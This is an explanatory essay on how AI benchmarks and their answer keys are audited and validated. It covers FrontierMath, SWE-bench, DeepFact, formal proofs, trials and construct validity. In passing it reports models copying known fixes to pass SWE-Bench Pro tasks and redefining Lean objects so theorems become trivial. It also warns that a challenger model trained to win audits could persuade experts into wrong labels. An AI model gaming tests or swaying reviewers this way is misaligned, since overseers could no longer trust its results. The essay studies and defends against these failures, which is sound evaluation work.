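FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When the benchmark launched, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and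 12 removed, or 147 of the original 350.

An audit counts only the errors that reviewers find, so a low error rate can mean that the questions are good or that the review wasn't thorough. The 5% and 42% figures describe largely the same kind of problem. Each problem can take a specialist hours or days to solve, so a quick second reading would miss many errors.

All scores rose on the corrected version, while rankings stayed similar. But the errors had already distorted a forecast. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in the main set had been solved by at least one model. It estimated that further attempts would not raise this above 70%, allowed for errors in another 10%, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

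Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in that set, or 43%. If the old key usually rejected right answers to those problems, the models had already solved nearly everything they could get credit for, and the apparent limit on their mathematical ability was mostly due to the key. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected main set.

### When repairs change the ranking

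GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has far fewer errors than FrontierMath had, but repairing it changed the model ranking more. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest before the revision and second highest after it. They give the share of invalid questions as about 5% in one place and as 88 of 997 (9%) in another.

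Repairing an answer key reverses the order of two models when the lower-scoring model gains more than the other by a margin larger than the original gap between them. On HLE, the models' original scores ranged from 20% to 40%, and their gains from the repair differed by less than 4 points. On GSM8K, the best models all score above 90%, so a few wrong answers in the key can affect their ranking more than real differences in ability do.

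For example, suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 answer keys are wrong. A strong model answers 930 of the other 950 questions correctly and matches none of the wrong keys. A weaker model answers 915 of the 950 correctly but also matches 20 of the wrong keys by making the same mistakes. The weaker model scores higher, 93.5% to 93.0%. With the 50 faulty questions removed, the strong model leads by 97.9% to 96.3%.

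| Benchmark | Questions with faults | Scores after repair | Ranking after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.49% (estimate) | changed | changed in some subjects |
| HLE, text-only | wording or answer revised in about 26% | up 7.8 to 11.5 points | same, apart from a tie |
| FrontierMath | 42% | higher for all models | similar |
| GSM8K | 5% to 9% | changed | DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second |

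### Finding suspect questions in the pattern of answers

Experts can't reread every question in a benchmark that has thousands, so Truong and colleagues use the answers of many models to decide which questions to check.

1. **The expectation.** Evaluators usually report a model's average score, which makes sense if the average captures everything relevant about its ability. Truong and colleagues prove that under this assumption, and if answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the chance of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. A better model is then more likely to get any question right. It follows that success on one question should never be negatively correlated with success on another, or with the total score.
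2. **The signal.** They compute three statistics for each question: its average correlation with the other questions, a score for how far its links with them exceed chance, and its correlation with the models' total scores. Questions with low or negative values come first in the queue for review.
3. **The check.** A language model can go through the suspects first and give a short reason for each verdict. A human expert then decides whether the question is flawed.

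An invented example with five models shows what the correlation with total scores detects. A 1 means the model's answer matched the key.

| Model's total score | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Correlation with total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Key contains a common slip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Key that no model matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

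The question in the middle row is suspicious because weaker models match its key and stronger ones do not. The question in the last row may also have a wrong key, but the correlation cannot reveal it because the models' results do not vary. Such questions need the other method, which looks for a single answer that all the models choose over the key's. Neither method finds a wrong key that every model matches.

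Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged. In GSM8K, an expert who picked questions at random would find flaws in about 9% of them. The 84% figure doesn't show what share of all flawed questions the method found, and on GSM8K each of the three statistics missed some invalid questions.

A negative correlation can also occur when the answer key is right. For example, if a mathematics benchmark includes a few questions about poetry, models that are good at mathematics may do worse on them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their signals become less reliable when a benchmark tests several skills, so an expert has to make the final decision.

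### DeepFact and the hidden items

The repairs described so far rely on experts to recognise a right answer when they check one. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested whether they can, using claims from research reports written by AI agents. They recruited specialists with doctoral-level training and at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the field. Each specialist proposed six research questions, received a report on each and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The specialists then judged whether sentences sampled from those reports were supported, inconclusive or contradicted, based on the scientific literature.

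About a quarter of the sentences were hidden test items with known answers. Huang and colleagues made most of them by inserting an error into a genuine sentence from a report. They modelled the errors on real failures of AI systems:

- errors in collecting evidence, such as citing the wrong paper;
- errors in analysing it, such as swapping cause and effect;
- errors in generalising from it, such as dropping a qualification.

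The other hidden items were true claims about narrow facts, such as a particular statistic. A language model checked that the cited source supported each claim, and a person confirmed it. The specialists knew they would face hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

Specialists working alone judged only 60.8% of the hidden items correctly, or 87 of the 143 in the benchmark's test set. This is good evidence that they overlook errors, because the researchers had planted the errors and so knew they were there without relying on anyone's opinion. The specialists also confirmed the hidden items afterwards, but that is weaker evidence because they had seen the intended answers by then.

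The hidden items are less informative about other mistakes. Of the 143 items, 120 contain a planted error and only 23 are true, so someone who marked every item as unsupported would score 84%. Specialists would therefore score higher just by becoming more suspicious. This cannot explain all of the later improvement, because the benchmark's final labels mark only 27% of the claims without planted errors as unsupported. But specialists could wrongly reject 6 of the 23 true items and still score 91% overall.

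Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those that AI systems make unprompted. A high score on the hidden items doesn't show that the specialists' labels are right for broad claims on which the literature is divided, because those claims lack the clear answer that a narrow statistic with a citation has.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues propose to treat the answer key as open to revision. Their procedure, *audit-then-score*, is a form of epistemic iteration with written arguments in place of instrument readings:

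1. A model, called the challenger, judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it has to submit a different label with evidence.
3. An auditor compares the challenger's case with the reasons on file for the current label, and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. Only then does the evaluator score the challenger, using the revised labels.

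In the experiment, the specialists' labels formed the initial key. The specialists then audited three increasingly capable challengers. Accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The audits took about a third of the specialists' total time, because fewer claims were in dispute each round. Of the 621 test claims, 361 needed specialist work in the first audit and 182 in the last.

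The paper breaks down how specialists responded to an agent's verdicts. The percentages match the accuracy before and after the first audit and convert into whole numbers of hidden items.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist right at first** | 64 items, all still right | 23 items, 19 still right |
| **Specialist wrong at first** | 40 items, 32 corrected | 16 items, none corrected |

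Auditors may defer to a fluent argument under this procedure. In the 63 cases where one side was right and the other wrong, the specialists ended up right in 51. They would have been right in 40 if they had always accepted the agent's verdict and in 23 if they had always kept their own, so they were weighing the evidence to some extent. But in 4 of those 23 cases (17%), they gave up a right answer for the agent's wrong one.

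That share could grow if developers trained a model to win audits. A challenger's score rises whenever the auditor accepts its proposal, even if the proposal is wrong, so the procedure rewards persuasion as well as accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried a stricter rule, changing a label only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed. This raised accuracy from about 86% to 88% in the second audit but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

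The 16 items in the last cell of the table are a bigger problem. The specialist and the agent made the same mistake, so there was no dispute to audit. Of the 80 hidden items on which they agreed, 20% had the wrong label, about the same share as among the disputed items after the audit. Later challengers can help by disputing what earlier ones accepted. This may partly explain why the number of wrong labels fell from 28 after the first audit to 13 after the third.

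### Do repaired keys favour the models that helped?

An answer key revised after a model disagrees with it will tend to match that model's verdicts. If each item is either supported or unsupported, two wrong verdicts on an item always match, so the size of this effect in the first audit can be calculated from the same table.

| Key used to score the agent | Items where the agent matches | Score |
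|---|---|---|
| Specialists' original labels | 64 + 16 = 80 | 56% |
| Labels after the audit | 64 + 32 + 16 + 4 = 116 | 81% |
| Correct answers | 64 + 40 = 104 | 73% |

The original key understated the agent's accuracy by 17 points, and the revised key overstated it by 8. The revised key counts as correct the 16 mistakes the agent shares with the specialists and the 4 it led them to make. An equally accurate model that made different mistakes would score lower.

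The paper's leading system, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for the best rival that used the same language model. But versions of DeepFact-Eval were also the challengers in the second and third audits, so they had helped determine the labels. This may have inflated the 14-point lead, though it probably doesn't explain all of it.

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on benchmarks it had not been used to build. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it scored 84.6%. They raised their estimate to 94.7% after reviewing its disagreements with the answer key. The lower figure is more cautious because they reviewed only those disagreements. On another benchmark, annotators relabelled disputed items without seeing the original labels or the system's verdicts, which at least kept them from deferring to either.

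HLE-Verified raises a similar question, because models took part in the review and the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from the repair, near the low end of the range, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it. But most models now do better on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones. Using the 26% estimate from above, GPT-5.2 scores about 40% on the unchanged questions and 52% on the repaired ones, while Grok 4.1 scores about 24% and 43%.

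Part of that difference may be harmless. The unchanged questions include the ones that the experts marked as uncertain, and some of those questions probably have wrong keys. Clearer wording would also make a repaired question easier. However, the same difference would appear if the experts had sometimes adopted an answer because several models gave it. Specialists could check for this by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the models' answers or the new key.

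For DeepFact's benchmark, Huang and colleagues plan several safeguards. They publish the reasons for each label, keep numbered versions with a change log, and report every score with the version used. A new challenger triggers an audit only if it beats the current labels on the hidden items, whose answers do not depend on any challenger. Once revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels, experts are to audit the benchmark again, in case the labels have drifted towards the tendencies of the models that challenged them.

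These safeguards matter more because Huang and colleagues intend to leave most future audits to AI agents. In their tests, an agent auditing another agent's verdicts always did better than the audited agent had done alone. But all three agents ran on OpenAI models, two of them on the same model, so they may share mistakes that none would dispute. The expert re-audit can catch such mistakes only if it includes undisputed claims. If 50 randomly chosen undisputed claims had been added to the 361 claims in the first audit, the experts would have had 14% more claims to check.

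## Do tests, proofs and real outcomes give a better reference than human judgement?

Evaluators who repair an answer key usually rely on an expert to decide which answer is right, and experts miss errors. They can avoid asking someone to judge each output if they test the program an AI system wrote, have a computer check its proof, or record what happened to the people who used its advice. But someone still has to write the tests, state the theorem or choose which outcome to record.

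### How hidden tests grade a program

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project has since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a change to the code. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes on the old code, and if it still passes after the patch, that suggests the patch has broken nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

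"The patch passed every test" is close to what Quine called an observation sentence, because anyone who runs the tests in the same environment will see the same result. We infer from that result that the patch fixes the issue. The inference can be wrong because the project's developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and other fixes may be just as good.

OpenAI tried to remove unfair problems in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair problems had survived. For this audit, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

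- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** demand a detail that the issue never mentions. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for extra behaviour. One original patch fixed three issues in a mathematics library, but the problem describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.
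- **Other faults** account for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16.4% of the 500 in the whole benchmark, since the other 362 were not audited. The audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict and unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. Reviewing only the model answers that don't match an answer key has the same bias.

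Narrow tests can reward a model for remembering a project's history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the Django project, required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that had never seen Django's release notes could have written an equally good patch without the parameter and failed the tests.

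### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched each project's code for conventions that might settle an apparent ambiguity. A researcher read their reports, made the final decision and marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five trained engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis, and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). Even on the other 37, "not broken" was never the engineers' most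 common label, so the number of broken tasks presumably depends on how serious a fault must be to count. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

There were four kinds of fault. Some instructions left out things the tests required, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this last fault the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

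The first three kinds should lower scores, yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passed 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105 of them. Weak tests can explain roughly 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. On the rest, the model must have met requirements that the instructions left out or got wrong, either by guessing correctly or by knowing the original fix. There is evidence that some models knew the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

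*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable as stated. This figure is compatible with OpenAI's estimate because it does not count tests that are too weak. Other researchers cannot easily compare the two audits task by task because, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without labels for individual tasks. He wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

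### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Open-source *maintainers*, who decide whether to merge changes into a project's code, can refuse a patch that passes fair tests. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, compared maintainers' decisions with test results in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have refused about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

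To measure that inconsistency, METR showed the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. The issues were old, and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many refusals probably concerned finishing touches. METR divided all acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers refuse good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch.

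The maintainers objected to some patches because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, which means the tests had missed a bug. They objected to others that worked because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments. The study is therefore better evidence about how to read test scores than about what current models can do.

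The tests seldom failed a patch that a maintainer would have merged. METR checked failed patches for 27 issues and found such a case in only one. This result and OpenAI's finding that many tests are unfair could both be true, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also have real faults. With only 27 issues, the true rate of wrongly failed patches could also be as high as 19%.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around merging. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require of a patch. Some requirements are "blockers", and a patch that misses one scores zero. The rest add to the score according to their weight. Several checks address faults in the older benchmarks:

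- An AI model adapts the tests to the names that the patch uses, so a missing `get_annotation` need not sink a good solution.
- The tests that the model wrote have to fail on the old code, or they would not have detected the bug.
- A script checks that the patch leaves unrelated files alone.
- An AI judge reviews style and design against the maintainer's instructions.

In one task, the model has to send all warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the current output could distinguish the two versions. The patch fails anyway, because if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the lines of one warning will end up in different places. That is a judgement about future maintenance, and Lu and colleagues accept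 that writing such requirements is subjective.

According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the second version has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in its October comparison, at 45.5%. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models listed, though the stricter requirements may not be the only cause, because the tasks also changed.

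FrontierCode judges patches by a maintainer's considered standard and does not assume that the project's past decisions were correct. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and an AI agent checking the tasks found a security flaw in one merged change. The standard is still human judgement, but the maintainer sets it once, in writing, before seeing the patch, and other people can look for weaknesses in it.

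### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI models well, because it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense when the checker will reject it. Fluent arguments sometimes persuaded human auditors in the DeepFact experiment, but fluency has no effect on the kernel's check.

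The largest example so far concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Experts took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, but to know what Claude proved, a mathematician only has to read the final statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms.

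She does have to read those. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes an accepted proof as a certificate "relative to its formal statement and assumptions". Three made-up examples show how someone could make a mistake when translating Fermat's claim into a formal language.

| Slip in the formal statement | Is the statement true? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c may be zero | No, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³ | Every attempted proof fails |
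| n must be above 2 and also below 2 | Yes, because no such n exists | The checker accepts a trivial proof |
| n must be above 3 | Yes | The checker accepts a proof that leaves out cubes |

The first slip will probably be noticed because nobody can prove the statement. The other two lead to valid proofs of the wrong claim, and only a person who compares the formal statement with Fermat's words will notice the error.

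Fermat's claim is short and needs only arithmetic, but most advanced theorems depend on many definitions, each of which could contain a mistake. AutoformBench tests whether AI models can prove 341 such theorems. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training wrote the formal statements, a second expert reviewed each one, and the researchers then checked them again with help from AI models. Arnal and colleagues also had to stop models from changing the question, because a model skilled in Lean can redefine a key object so that the theorem becomes trivial. The grader therefore copies the model's proof into a fresh version of the task, checks that the statement and its definitions are unchanged, and has a second kernel check the proof again. These checks protect the experts' statement, but people still have to judge whether it means the same thing as the textbook theorem.

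### Proofs about 123 software libraries

People can also prove that a program has certain properties. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries as part of a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The starting point was fuzz testing, in which a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because even those of 100 bytes far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB to 239 of these test programs. They show that each program will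 finish normally on any of these inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code).

This guarantee is far stronger than any set of tests, but it covers only one property. A library that turned every photograph into a blank rectangle would satisfy it, unless that made one of the library's own assertions fail. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger files or parts of the library that the 239 test programs never reach. It applies to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so it holds for a real machine only if the model describes that machine correctly.

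The narrowness probably helped Claude work on so many libraries. "Does not crash" means the same for a library that reads images as for one that reads fonts, so nobody had to write down what each library is for. A proof that the images are right would need a separate definition of "right" for every format. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They published this on the website of their verification company, which sells help with those choices, but the limit they describe follows from what a checker does. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

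The hospital could run into this problem too. Suppose it buys a program that recommends painkiller doses, with a proof that the program never recommends more than 2,400 milligrams a day. If that limit comes from the outdated guideline, the proof is valid but patients still suffer kidney damage.

### What a randomized trial records

An answer key contains the outputs that someone considers right, whereas a randomized trial records what happens when people use an AI system and when similar people do not. Researchers assign the system at random, so any other differences between the two groups, such as in age or skill, are due to luck. If the groups' results differ by more than luck would plausibly produce, the system is the likely cause.

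METR ran a randomised trial with software developers in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. METR later wrote that the slowdown had surprised experts partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. In this trial, both the developers' own judgement and the benchmark score were misleading about speed.

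Results like this are expensive to get and soon go out of date. The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, and developers now use much more capable ones. Its result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39% longer.

Detecting differences in rare outcomes takes far larger trials. Suppose one medical chatbot harms 1 in 1,000 patients and another harms 2 in 1,000. A hospital would need about 23,500 patients for each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, though it could score both against an answer key in an afternoon.

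Someone also has to choose the outcome. METR chose time, which the developers reported themselves, but a company might care more about how many bugs turn up a year later. If the hospital counts only kidney injuries, a chatbot that refuses to discuss painkillers will look excellent even if it leaves many patients in pain. Researchers have to choose the outcome before they see the data, because if they measure ten unrelated outcomes and the AI system affects none of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

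A trial also provides little evidence about individual outputs. Most people who take too much of a painkiller for a few days recover, so a patient's recovery does not show that the advice was good. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient with different advice. A trial can show the hospital that one chatbot harms fewer people than another, but the hospital will still need pharmacologists to judge which of the 100 answers were unsafe.

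### Where the judgement goes

| Reference | What people observe | What they infer | What someone specifies beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Each test passes or fails | The program does what the user wanted | The tests, and instructions that match them |
| Formal proof | The checker accepts the proof | The theorem or program has the intended property | The formal statement, its definitions and any model of the machine |
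| Randomized trial | Outcomes in each group | The AI system caused the difference, and would do so elsewhere | The outcome, the waiting time, the participants and the alternative |

In each case, people make the main judgement before the AI system produces anything, then apply that same judgement to every output. This removes the inconsistency of raters who grade one output at a time, and it gives critics a fixed text to examine. But a mistake in that text affects every result that depends on it, as the outdated guideline affected the doctors' labels.

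The best reference depends on how fully people can write down what they want. "Never crashes on a file under 64 MB" is a complete requirement, so a proof of it is better evidence than any reviewer's opinion. A maintainer's judgement adds something that tests miss when the requirement is "fits well into this project", which nobody can fully specify. For "will not harm the patient", a trial comes closest to an adequate reference, if the hospital can wait for the results and agrees on what counts as harm.

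People can test a specification by trying to satisfy it without doing what its author wanted. FrontierCode does this routinely. Each task's author looks for a bad patch that would pass, then writes a good patch in an unusual way to see whether it fails. The hospital could do the same before a trial by asking a doctor to describe the worst chatbot that would still cause no kidney injuries.

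## How can a reference be valid for something nobody observes directly?

A kidney injury or a passed software test can serve as a *criterion*, an outcome that people can record and that a measurement should match or predict. A chatbot's trustworthiness is a *construct*, a property that people can only infer from signs of it. Developers also make claims about helpfulness, honesty, reasoning ability and good judgement, and an evaluator cannot look up the true value of any of these. Psychologists had the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, and responded by testing a measure against many predictions instead of a single reference.

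### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, began with cases where a single reference is enough. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks only has to check whether the scores predict good work. A teacher can draw the words for a spelling test at random from a list of those the pupils should know. But nobody has a complete list of what counts as anxiety, or an outcome that everyone accepts as a perfect measure of it. A psychologist who insists on a perfect measure will have to keep looking for a better criterion to check the last one against.

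Their main example is an imaginary test, X. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If a psychologist uses X only to predict sweating, that number is all she needs. If she says X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat too. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about other situations.

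| What the psychologist compares with scores on X | Correlation |
|---|---|
| An existing anxiety questionnaire | 0.68 |
| Loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Social class, career aims and values | negligible |

An anxious person should do worse under electric shocks, but there is no obvious reason why an ambitious one should. Ambition should correlate with career aims, but X does not. The psychologist can now be fairly confident that X measures anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety accounts for all the results.

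Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of predictions a "nomological network", a term that Trochim's *The Nomological Network* traces to the Greek for "lawful". This applies holism to testing, so if two tests that should correlate do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. A low correlation may also reflect only noise, because unreliable scores weaken every correlation. A correlation can also be too high. A questionnaire about attitudes to the church should give churchgoers higher scores than other people, but if it separated the two groups perfectly, it would be measuring attendance.

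People can also come to trust a test more than the reference they first used to justify it. Psychologists originally valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would ask what had misled the teachers. They compared this to the way people came to trust thermometers over the sense of touch.

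The comparison is generous to intelligence tests, because people can refine a measure and a construct together without correcting a mistake they started with. Thompson (2023) argues in *Path-Dependence in Measurement* that this has happened with questionnaires about racial discrimination, which focus on how individuals treat each other and neglect institutions. Covering institutions would be a new questionnaire's main advantage, but it would probably also lower the questionnaire's correlation with existing ones. Psychologists who use that correlation as a test of validity would then rate the new questionnaire as less valid.

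In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished *convergent validity*, which means that a measure correlates with other measures of the same construct, from *discriminant validity*, which means that it correlates less with measures of different constructs. They also warned that two tests may correlate because they share a method, such as a self-report questionnaire.

Samuel Messick brought all these kinds of evidence together in the 1980s and 1990s. He held that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The two basic faults he described are leaving out part of the construct and letting something else affect the scores. He also counted the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity. Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 that this makes validity too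 complicated. In their view, a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. Their definition is clearer, but a psychologist still needs evidence like that in the table to judge whether anxiety causes the scores on X.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against a network of predictions, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

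### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) adapts these ideas to AI. It asks evaluators to state the *claim* they want to make, identify its *object* (the criterion or construct the claim is about), and check whether the *evidence* supports the claim. The wider the gap between what they measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need.

Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the textbook claim reasonable because, they say, Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. The inference is weaker than they suggest, because the Olympiad keeps to school mathematics. This matters little,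 since the claim is about a criterion and anyone can test it by giving the system the textbook questions. No single test would settle the claim about expert reasoning.

Suppose the doctors label 95% of the hospital chatbot's answers "safe". The table applies the framework to three claims the hospital might want to make from this result.

| Claim | Object | Evidence the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
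| These doctors would pass about 95% of its answers to similar questions | The criterion it measured | A random sample of such questions |
| Patients who follow its advice will rarely injure their kidneys | A different criterion | Patient records or a trial |
| The chatbot is safe | A construct | Several measures that should agree, and some that should not |

A benchmark that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore advise against discarding a benchmark just because it does not measure something as broad as reasoning. But broad claims matter to regulators. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, a construct that nobody observes directly. Developers of models that pose such a risk have extra duties.

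### How well benchmark makers justify their claims

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

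Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. The reviewers set a low bar, counting authors who only suggested that their design captured what users want. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers read each of 46 articles and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524.

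Some benchmarks have the first of Messick's faults because their makers used whatever questions were available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

### Do benchmarks for the same thing agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings, and grouped them by the concept each is supposed to measure. They had no validated benchmark to use as a reference, so they compared each benchmark with the others in its group and with those in other groups, a comparison most benchmark makers skip.

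Benchmarks for capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning ranked the models similarly, and about as similarly when they tested different capabilities as when they tested the same one. A developer who reports separate scores for knowledge and reasoning may therefore be reporting nearly the same thing twice. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often disagreed with each other. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because bias may be several properties that need not occur together. If so, a developer who reports a single "bias" score has to say which of those properties it measures.

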